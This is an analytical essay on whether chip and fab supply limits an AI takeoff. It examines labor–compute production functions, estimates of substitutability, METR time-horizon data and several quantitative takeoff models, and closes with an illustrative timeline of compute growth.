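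The loop's speed therefore depends heavily on how far AI can shorten the delays. In his more optimistic calculations, Binder removes all regulatory delays and assumes that robots match the fastest builds on record, such as Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took 168 days. He still treats the time a fab needs to raise its yield as a physical minimum that AI could not eliminate. If a fab took 13 months to build, as in Taiwan, and another 11 to reach full output, the delay would be two years. With *r* = 1, capacity would then grow about 1.5× a year.

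In one Forethought scenario, AI software improves enormously over a few months and the resulting AI develops technology that makes fabs much quicker to build, so the delays shrink before the loop begins. In its gradual scenario, software and chip technology do not accelerate by themselves, so faster progress requires new fabs. AI initially improves at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as robots expand the supply of chips.

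## How compute supply limits experiments and algorithmic progress

Forethought's scenario of enormous software gains within a few months can happen only if AI finds better algorithms without many more chips to test them on.

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as compute saved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines a method that reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute as a threefold gain. Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on one scale, gives about 6×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an older estimate of 3× for 2012–2023 and finds 16× to 60× for 2023–2025. The older estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to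 predict text, while MIRI's figure includes later training. MIRI's figure also tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, usually after a model trained with more compute had already reached it.

### Why better algorithms take compute

Researchers can find some good ideas through small experiments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants use eight H100s to train a model with 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One early record came from Muon, a new way of making those adjustments that developers later used on far larger models. But the AI evaluator METR warns in its 2026 analysis, *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, that training at this scale may differ substantially from frontier training. The contest's records also leave out failed ideas, so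 they don't show how much compute people used to find the good ones.

Other ideas show most of their benefit only at large scale. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives a hypothetical example involving mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ (Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). One H100 at full speed could do the small run in 14 hours but would need 160 years for the large one. A lab that could run only small tests might see too little benefit to pursue the idea. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a real case, in which the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM grows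 as developers scale up.

A lab divides its chips among experiments, training and serving paying users, and in a takeoff it would also need chips to run the AIs doing research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, running AI systems and training as three separate bottlenecks, any of which could slow progress.

Public data on how labs divide their compute are poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) relies on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. A later paper with the same lead author assumes that training takes only a tenth of all research and development compute. That would leave nine times as much for experiments as for training, which is 27 times the ratio in the earlier paper.

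Labs can also change how they divide compute between training and experiments. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that labs could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another year or two, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share and experiments a smaller one.

### How labor and compute combine

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. The one that appears most often in this debate is

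$$Y = \left(\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *L* is research labor (human or AI) and *K* is the compute available for experiments. All three are relative to today, so they start at 1. The weight *α* sets how much labor matters, and *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 0 the formula becomes $L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, but if *ρ* is negative, some shortages are too large for any amount of labor to offset.

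Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, works through the case where *α* = 0.5, *ρ* = −0.2 and compute stays at 1. As labor grows without limit, $L^{-0.2}$ shrinks to zero, which leaves

$$Y = 0.5^{1/(-0.2)} = 0.5^{-5} = 32$$

So an unlimited number of AI researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. With *ρ* = −0.5, the limit is 0.5⁻², or 4 times.

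| Research labor (today = 1) | Pace at *ρ* = 0 | Pace at *ρ* = −0.2 | Pace at *ρ* = −0.5 | Pace at *ρ* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 10 | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.3× | 1.8× |
| 100 | 10× | 6.0× | 3.3× | 2.0× |
| 1,000 | 32× | 10× | 3.8× | 2.0× |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32× | 4× | 2× |

For any negative *ρ* the ceiling is $(1-\alpha)^{1/\rho}K$, so doubling compute doubles it, from 32 to 64 or from 4 to 8. Delays in building fabs would therefore limit algorithmic progress by slowing the ceiling's growth. If experiment compute kept growing 2.5× a year, a ceiling of 32 would rise to 80 after one year and 200 after two. At 4× a year, it would rise to 128 and then 512. If a takeoff surprised chipmakers, the ceiling would mostly follow the slower path, because the extra fabs would open years later.

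Chips also become more useful as AI labor becomes more plentiful. At *ρ* = −0.2, doubling experiment compute today would speed up progress by 40%. With 1,000 times as much labor, the same doubling would speed it up by 73%. And because AI researchers run on chips, having more chips can raise *L* as well as *K*. A lab could get some of this gain immediately by turning away users and running experiments on the freed chips, but only once. If experiments already used a third of its chips, this could at most triple its experiment compute.

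The ceiling depends on *α* as well as *ρ*, and Davidson assumes *α* = 0.5. With *ρ* = −0.2, that gives a ceiling of 32. The ceiling rises to about 255 if *α* is 0.67, a published estimate for OpenAI, and falls to 6 if *α* is 0.3.

### The case that compute binds

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they complete with 50% reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute used to develop the models also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the two trends and predicts that if compute growth halves, time horizon growth will halve too.

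Their argument has two steps. The first is that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. The second is that efficiency improves according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where *E* is experiment compute, *λ* measures the return to more experiments, and a positive *β* means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. Dividing by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. For that rate to stay constant, $A^{\beta}$ has to grow as fast as $E^{\lambda}$, so in the long run

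$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

where $g_A$ and $g_E$ are the continuous growth rates of efficiency and experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. With that value, experiment compute growing 2.5× a year would support efficiency gains of about 2.4× a year, and compute growing 4× a year would support 3.7×. If experiment compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would eventually fade out.

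Slower compute growth slows AI progress both by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing algorithmic progress. If research and development compute grew 2× a year instead of 4×, which is half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The equation has no term for labor, so adding AI researchers would not speed up progress without more experiments. The model therefore excludes the software loop by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues state this explicitly and say their forecasts hold only until such a loop begins, if it ever does.

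They tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of training compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

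The fit is decent over about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattens somewhat at the top. Most of the time-horizon estimates also come from other benchmarks rather than METR's own tasks. More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show what makes them improve, and the claim that experiments rather than labor drive algorithmic progress remains an assumption.

The researchers used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that a model able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the time before them falls in the slow period. If returns to compute flatten at high levels, the delays grow, from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

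An appendix adds human staff to the equation, growing 1.6× a year as at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small only because labor grows slowly. If AI made research labor grow 10× a year while compute grew 2.5×, the same formula would give a slowdown of only about 23%.

### Can labor replace compute?

Economists have estimated *ρ* for other industries, mostly from how factories combine workers and machines. Davidson reports a range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling of between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, about −0.4, to argue that the software loop would soon stall. That value implies a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace.

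Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research, because they come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff might raise it by several factors of ten. Longer-run estimates also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggests that firms gradually reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks, though that speed is a guess, and the reorganisation might itself take many experiments.

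The industrial estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best in the company, and the median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a very good researcher can save a lot of compute by choosing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and learning more from small ones. A washing-machine factory offers few similar opportunities, and Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI.

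His most interesting reply is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The number of experiments researchers can run, which looked fixed, would then grow during the software loop.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms do not allow more of them, because the largest models use the better algorithms too. Davidson responds that the world can run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress did not slow over that period, as it should have if these experiments were essential.

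This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck view. It is weaker evidence against milder versions, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade, which may have made up for part of the loss. The growth of training runs could also have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new algorithms. If many algorithms work better at larger scale, existing ones would have become more useful as the runs grew.

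Davidson has since considered that effect and thinks it is small. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the apparent gain in algorithmic efficiency is 3.3×. To exclude the effect of larger runs, the company would have to train the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, and the gain in his example would then be 2.5×. He asks labs to publish this comparison.

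Overall, Davidson thought in 2025 that *ρ* most likely lay between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### What the labs' own choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute at AI labs. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of computing power fell steeply relative to researchers' pay. A lab should respond by using much more compute per researcher if the two inputs can easily replace each other, but should change that ratio little if it needs them in fixed proportions.

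Economists summarise this response as the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is related to *ρ* by

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

There is a ceiling if *σ* is below 1, but not if it is above 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* in two ways, and got one value above 1 and one below.

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of *σ* was 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this estimate, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

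They then counted the near-frontier experiments a lab could run, meaning experiments the size of its largest training runs. These have become more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If the price of each operation halves while the largest run grows fourfold, a frontier-sized experiment costs twice as much. Labs nevertheless kept spending more on compute relative to staff, which suggests they could not replace these experiments with more labor. The estimate of *σ* was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, unlimited AI labor would not speed up progress at all unless the number of experiments also grew.

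The two results come from the same purchases but differ in what the researchers assume an experiment is. Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs, constant. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. It probably also pushes that estimate towards zero, because they calculated research compute from training compute, and controlling for training compute will therefore explain most of the variation in it.

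The first estimate is shaky too, since it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves the estimate from above 1 to below it. An estimate of 0.89 corresponds to a *ρ* of −0.12, which with *α* at 0.5 gives a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace. That ceiling would hardly matter at the start of a takeoff, though it might later.

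### Faster progress in 2026

The past year is a rough test of whether compute supply limits algorithmic progress, because AI progress seems to have sped up while compute growth stayed close to its trend. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice the earlier rate.

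If time horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, the exponential growth rate of labs' research compute would also have had to nearly double, for example from 4× to 15× a year. Neither the world's chip supply nor the leading labs' spending has grown nearly that fast. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. At the new rate, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027, well before 2029, the date Whitfill and colleagues gave assuming no compute slowdown.

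So proportionality failed, at least for now, but this doesn't show that AI labor was the reason. METR now uses new, harder tasks, which may account for part of the change. Labs may also have moved compute towards training agents for this kind of software work. The paper's forecast of a delay remains untested, because the slowdown in OpenAI's spending that it mainly addressed would not begin until around 2028.

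METR studied the cause more directly, by examining Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz (2026) lists the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. According to a summary by Globaia, it had changed its mind about those bottlenecks several times and thought it might be missing some. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

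Labor had grown faster, compute had not, and progress still roughly doubled, which Davidson thinks rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*). He does not think this rules out bottlenecks that take effect later, which he always considered more plausible.

Under the production function, even this may be slightly too strong. To double the pace with compute fixed and *α* at 0.5, a lab would need 4 times as much labor at *ρ* = 0, 4.5 times at −0.2 and 5.8 times at −0.5. At *ρ* = −1, the pace could approach double but never reach it, however much labor the lab added. But METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.6, even *ρ* = −1 would be consistent with that, given four times as much labor. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimates that coding agents alone make an individual Anthropic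 researcher more than twice as productive. For labor gains of about that size, the results in every column of the table are nearly the same.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in late 2026, arguing that Anthropic's acceleration looks like one OpenAI went through in 2024, when it began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. In this method, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused OpenAI's speed-up. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also links the earlier speed-up to reasoning models, and found no acceleration on one test that suits their training less well. If Anthropic was mostly catching up on a known method, its record is weak evidence about whether labor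 can replace compute. METR's investigators saw internal evidence that the blogger did not, which is a reason to favour their account, but outsiders cannot inspect that evidence.

### Why OpenAI's models began to predict text better

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed those data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline should instead slow, since each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

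The data cover 13 models, tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The sample is small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the kink is a measurement artifact, though he doubts it. Even if the kink is real, better algorithms and larger training runs both lower loss, so we can't tell from a fall in loss how much each contributed.

A LessWrong user explains the steep fall in loss without relying on AIs doing research or on new fabs (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*). On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved its problems around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, using plenty of spare compute. The earlier record fits this well. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss despite coming out almost three years apart, which is strange for a company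 whose compute was growing several-fold each year. Much of the steep fall would then be catching up, and it should slow once the backlog runs out. If loss kept falling at the new rate through 2027, this explanation would be much harder to defend.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capabilities index (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Among open models with the same loss, capabilities have risen about half as fast as at the open-model frontier (Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*). So a lab that could not enlarge its pretraining runs could still look for progress elsewhere, although reinforcement learning also takes compute.

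OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but two broad capability indexes did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone explains the gap, a sevenfold change in the slope of loss is poor evidence for anything close to a sevenfold acceleration in useful algorithmic progress.

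### Small training runs and scarce chips

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He concludes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, but both sides can cite the training figure.

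Anthropic could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five days on the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents it rents at Colossus 1, running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. The size of the final training run therefore can't have been Anthropic's main constraint, and a modest shortage of chips need not stop a lab from training a frontier model.

But most of a lab's compute must then go to other things, such as serving users and running experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His statement is consistent with the view that progress comes from better algorithms, which depend on experiments, but also with Anthropic needing most of its chips for customers while its researchers manage with few. Anthropic would have to publish how much compute its experiments use, and how quickly that amount has grown compared with its research output, to show which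 explanation is right.

Chip prices are another possible clue to the value of *ρ*, but a weak one. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices should rise if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, and rents did rise about 30% in early 2026. But the production function predicts higher rents for almost any value of *ρ*, because more labor makes each chip more productive whether or not there is a ceiling. Ordinary demand from paying users would also raise rents.

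The two values of *ρ* would be easier to tell apart with more AI labor. If research labor reached ten times its present level with experiment compute unchanged, progress would be 3.2 times as fast as today at *ρ* = 0 and 2.3 times as fast at *ρ* = −0.5, and current measurements could easily miss that difference. With a hundred times the labor, progress would be 10 times as fast at *ρ* = 0 and 3.3 times as fast at *ρ* = −0.5. Progress has a hard ceiling at *ρ* = −0.5, so by then a lab would gain little from adding AI researchers and would have to wait for more chips.

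## What takeoff models say about compute growth

Two of the four main quantitative models of takeoff calculate how fast compute will grow. The other two take its growth as given, so even if AI becomes enormously valuable in these models, chip orders don't increase in response.

The oldest of these models is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) then introduced the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa cut that model from 33 parameters to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

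| Model | Compute growth | Does AI's value raise spending on chips? | Does AI speed up hardware research? | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Result | Yes, once investors and governments notice it | Yes | One year for better hardware |
| GATE | Result | Yes, even before the revenue arrives | Only through larger budgets | None, but fast expansion costs more |
| AI Futures Model | Input | No | No | Only those reflected in the input |
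| METR's model | Input | No | No | Only those reflected in the input |

The models' predictions are hard to compare because each model forecasts something different. Davidson estimates the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The AI Futures Project estimates the time from AI that can replace a lab's coding staff to superintelligence. Kwa predicts the date when AI can do 99% of AI research and development, and GATE mainly models the world economy.

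### Models that calculate the chip supply

In Davidson's model, governments and investors "wake up" to AI's potential and spend as much as they usefully can. From then on, compute growth depends on how fast the industry can make and improve chips. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the number of chips made would grow about 1.25× a year. Davidson got this by averaging rough ranges based on TSMC's revenue growth, munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a fab. He would be surprised by growth below 1.1× or above 1.5×, but called his estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

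The 1.25× figure now looks a little low for an all-out effort to increase chip supply, because TSMC is already expanding its combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity at that rate while still wary of overbuilding.

Chips also improve in the model. Davidson estimated that larger research budgets would raise the yearly gain in computing power per dollar from about 1.3× to as much as 2.4×, though only after many years. Total computing power would therefore grow about 1.6× a year at first and 3× a year later. AI that did part of the hardware research would speed up this growth further.

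AI compute has recently grown faster than 1.6× a year partly because AI has taken wafers from other products. Davidson treats this kind of shift separately, as a rise in the share of the world's computing power that goes into the largest training run. He expected that this share could rise 10- to 1,000-fold. The shift is central to his takeoffs of less than a year, which leave little time for new production.

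The model also delays better hardware by one year. When a reader asked whether the delay should be longer, Davidson explained that one year is an average across improvements that need new fabs and those that don't. After that year, chipmakers still need months or years to produce enough of the new chips to affect the world's total. He agreed that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

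An average delay of one year is a poor guide to a short takeoff. One year is about right for a new design that existing fabs can make. An improvement that needs a new fab would take at least three years, so the model makes it available at least two years too early.

Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The odds also depend heavily on how much compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His median estimate was 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to about 10³¹ raised the chance of a takeoff under a year from 25% to about 40%.

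The model originally predicted such AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model with newer data brings the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE instead calculates compute growth from the choices of an imaginary planner, who divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. More compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute. Research spending also makes new chips better, while about 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

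The planner never has to wait for a fab. Instead, chips cost more when the stock expands faster. If *x* is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the planner pays the normal price multiplied by

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

where *a* and *χ* set how steeply costs rise. *GATE* considers values of *χ* above 2, partly because fabs take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. With the made-up values *a* = 1 and *χ* = 3, adding as much compute as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip. Adding twice as much costs 4.3 times the normal price, so the total bill is 3.7 times as large.

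Rising costs are a reasonable way to describe overtime pay, rushed deliveries and bidding wars, but they work badly for a fab that nobody has started building, because it can't produce chips next month at any price. *GATE* acknowledges that limits on advanced chip manufacturing could restrict compute in ways that its rising costs do not fully capture.

### Why GATE's planner spends $25 trillion at once

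*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with GATE's default settings, the optimal amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Buyers actually spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year.

The planner spends so much because full automation would be so valuable. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task could produce much of that value. Suppose an extra $25 trillion of investment brought full automation forward by one year. If AI then did only 60% of the work that people are now paid for, the gain would be $30 trillion, more than the investment. The planner also knows in advance that full automation is possible and counts the benefits to everyone, whereas a company counts only its own profits.

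Potlogea and Ho tested two of these assumptions. The initial investment barely changed when they assumed that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes cut investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still roughly $16 trillion, or 80 times what buyers spent on AI chips.

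Potlogea and Ho suggest several other explanations for the gap, but could not say which matters most. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or doubt that AI can do physical work without expensive robots. They may be slow to accept that the world could change so much, or they may see flaws in the model that its builders missed.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the web page that launched the model, had already called such a large immediate investment unrealistic and advised readers to treat the results as qualitative. Under the model's default settings, the world economy also grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

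They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That may be right, but we can learn little from it about how fast the supply of chips could grow. $25 trillion is about 200 times TSMC's total revenue in 2025, and most of it would only have driven up the price of chips, land and electricity. A planner who had to wait three years for a fab would probably spend much less in the first year and order more fabs for later.

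### Models that take compute as given

The AI Futures Model and METR's model describe in more detail how AI research speeds up, but leave out the chip industry's response. Both models take compute growth as an input, and nothing that happens in the simulation can change it.

In the AI Futures Model, a lab's progress depends on its compute, its human staff, how much coding AI can do and how well AI chooses experiments (its "research taste"). With median settings, improvements in research taste alone would not keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling is faster than the last. Growing compute and better coding also help, so a takeoff can continue even when research taste alone is not enough.

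Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts the model's results by hand for what it omits. With his settings, the model's estimate of the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence is 26% within one year and 43% within three. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because AI could automate hardware research, chip production and the wider economy, and because labs could switch to research that needs less compute. The much larger adjustment over three years makes sense, because new hardware would have more time to arrive.

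The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in its first update of 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, brought forward his median date for automated coding from late 2029.

In METR's model, algorithmic efficiency *S* improves according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *C* is compute. The researchers work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do half, each remaining task gets twice as many researchers. The constants *α* and *ζ* set how much labor and compute matter, and a higher *β* makes further improvements harder to find.

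In the model, compute speeds up research directly and also makes the resulting AI more capable, because *f* rises with *C* multiplied by *S*. METR assumes that compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029 and 2× in 2030, with growth slowing gradually to 1.25× a year by 2058. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

Progress has no ceiling in this model, because labor and compute combine as in the *ρ* = 0 case of the research production function. Kwa argues that this hardly matters, since the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he studies. But in simulations that reach 99% automation around 2030, each human or AI researcher has much less compute than researchers have today. A chip shortage would slow progress most in those simulations.

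The compute inputs seem reasonable for the next year or two. An earlier forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's compute 3.4× a year until December 2027. The world's stock in fact tripled during 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5× a year, and its compute somewhat faster because chips are becoming more efficient. The inputs are much less certain after 2029, when a takeoff might change how many chips the world makes.

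### What happens if compute growth changes

Slower compute growth delays AI in all the published comparisons, but the length of the delay varies widely. The AI Futures Project compared its new model with the one behind *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025. The forecast date for AI that far outperforms a lab's human coders moved five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year of that shift came from assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and another came from counting experiment compute as an input to research. Whitfill and colleagues found a four-year delay for month-long tasks, but their main model does not include the possibility that AI labor could make up for missing compute.

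Kwa tested how his results depend on most of his parameters. The date was most sensitive to *β* and to how much more capable AI has to become to automate further tasks. He did not report results for different compute growth, but they can be calculated from his equations. With each parameter at the middle of its range, the equations give 99% automation around the end of 2032, close to his median. The table shows the results when only compute growth changes, starting in January 2027.

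| Compute growth from 2027 | Approximate date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 4× a year | Autumn 2030 |
| 2.6× a year until the end of 2029, then 4× | Late summer 2031 |
| 2.6× a year throughout | Early 2032 |
| METR's assumption (2.6×, then slowing) | End of 2032 |
| 1.6× a year | 2036 |
| None | After 2050 |

If compute growth rises from 2.6× to 4× a year immediately, the date comes forward by about 16 months. If the faster growth starts three years later, as it might if it depended on new fabs, the date comes forward by only about six months. By then AI can already do about 95% of the work, so the extra chips have little time to help.

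A slowdown has a larger effect. If compute grows 1.6× a year instead of 2.6× (half as fast on a logarithmic scale), 99% automation comes about four years later. With no growth, AI can do a little over 80% of the research in 2033 and improves very slowly after that.

These dates probably overstate the importance of compute, because Kwa assigns 65–88% of the weight in research to compute and only the rest to labor. If labor mattered more, the dates would be closer together.

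### When better software runs out

Forethought describes the same possibilities in words. In its gradual scenario, progress can't accelerate until robots and new fabs are built, but it eventually becomes fast enough to double AI's effective compute in months or less.

Its bumpy scenario begins with a rapid software takeoff. Better algorithms raise effective compute about 1,000-fold, then progress slows because further gains are hard to find. AI-driven improvements in chip technology and production later become the main source of growth, but they start fairly slowly.

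The slow stretch in between could last years. If the compute stock grew 2.5× a year and algorithms stopped improving, each further tenfold increase would take two and a half years. At 4× a year, it would take about 20 months. In some simulations in the AI Futures Model, takeoff similarly stalls until the lab gets more compute. The model takes compute as an input, so it cannot show investors responding to this shortage by ordering more chips.

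There would be a strong reason to build extra fabs, because AI would already be far more capable than today and more chips would be the clearest way to improve it further. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, so a lab could train 12 in succession during a three-year fab project. The software takeoff could therefore be over before the first extra fab opened, but that fab would still open in time to end the period of slow progress that followed.

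### An illustrative timeline

The timeline below is an illustration, not a forecast. In it, the value of AI jumps at the start of 2029, chipmakers immediately believe that the demand will last, and money is plentiful. Without the jump, the compute added each year would have kept doubling.

**Within one year**, chip rents rise first, and leading labs outbid other firms for existing data centres. Labs can also move chips from serving paying users to research within days. Chip designers then buy wafers meant for phones and computers, which by 2029 could at most double the supply of AI chips. The first extra chips ship after four to six months, if memory and packaging lines can handle them.

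**One to three years after the jump**, new chip designs reach volume production and gradually replace the old ones. Packaging plants expand, and companies finish data centres that they started after the jump. If a major fab upgrade takes two years, as Epoch AI estimates, the first extra output from upgrades arrives in 2031.

After three years, the first extra fabs open (in 2031 or 2032) and then increase production. More lithography machines also arrive, because ASML and its suppliers have had time to train staff and expand their workshops. By then, robots may be good enough to help build the next group of fabs.

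In the next table, the extra additions are assumptions chosen to fit this sequence. The effect on the stock follows from them, ignoring retirements.

| Year after the jump | Additions compared with the old trend | Stock at year end compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15× | 1.08× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 1.3× |
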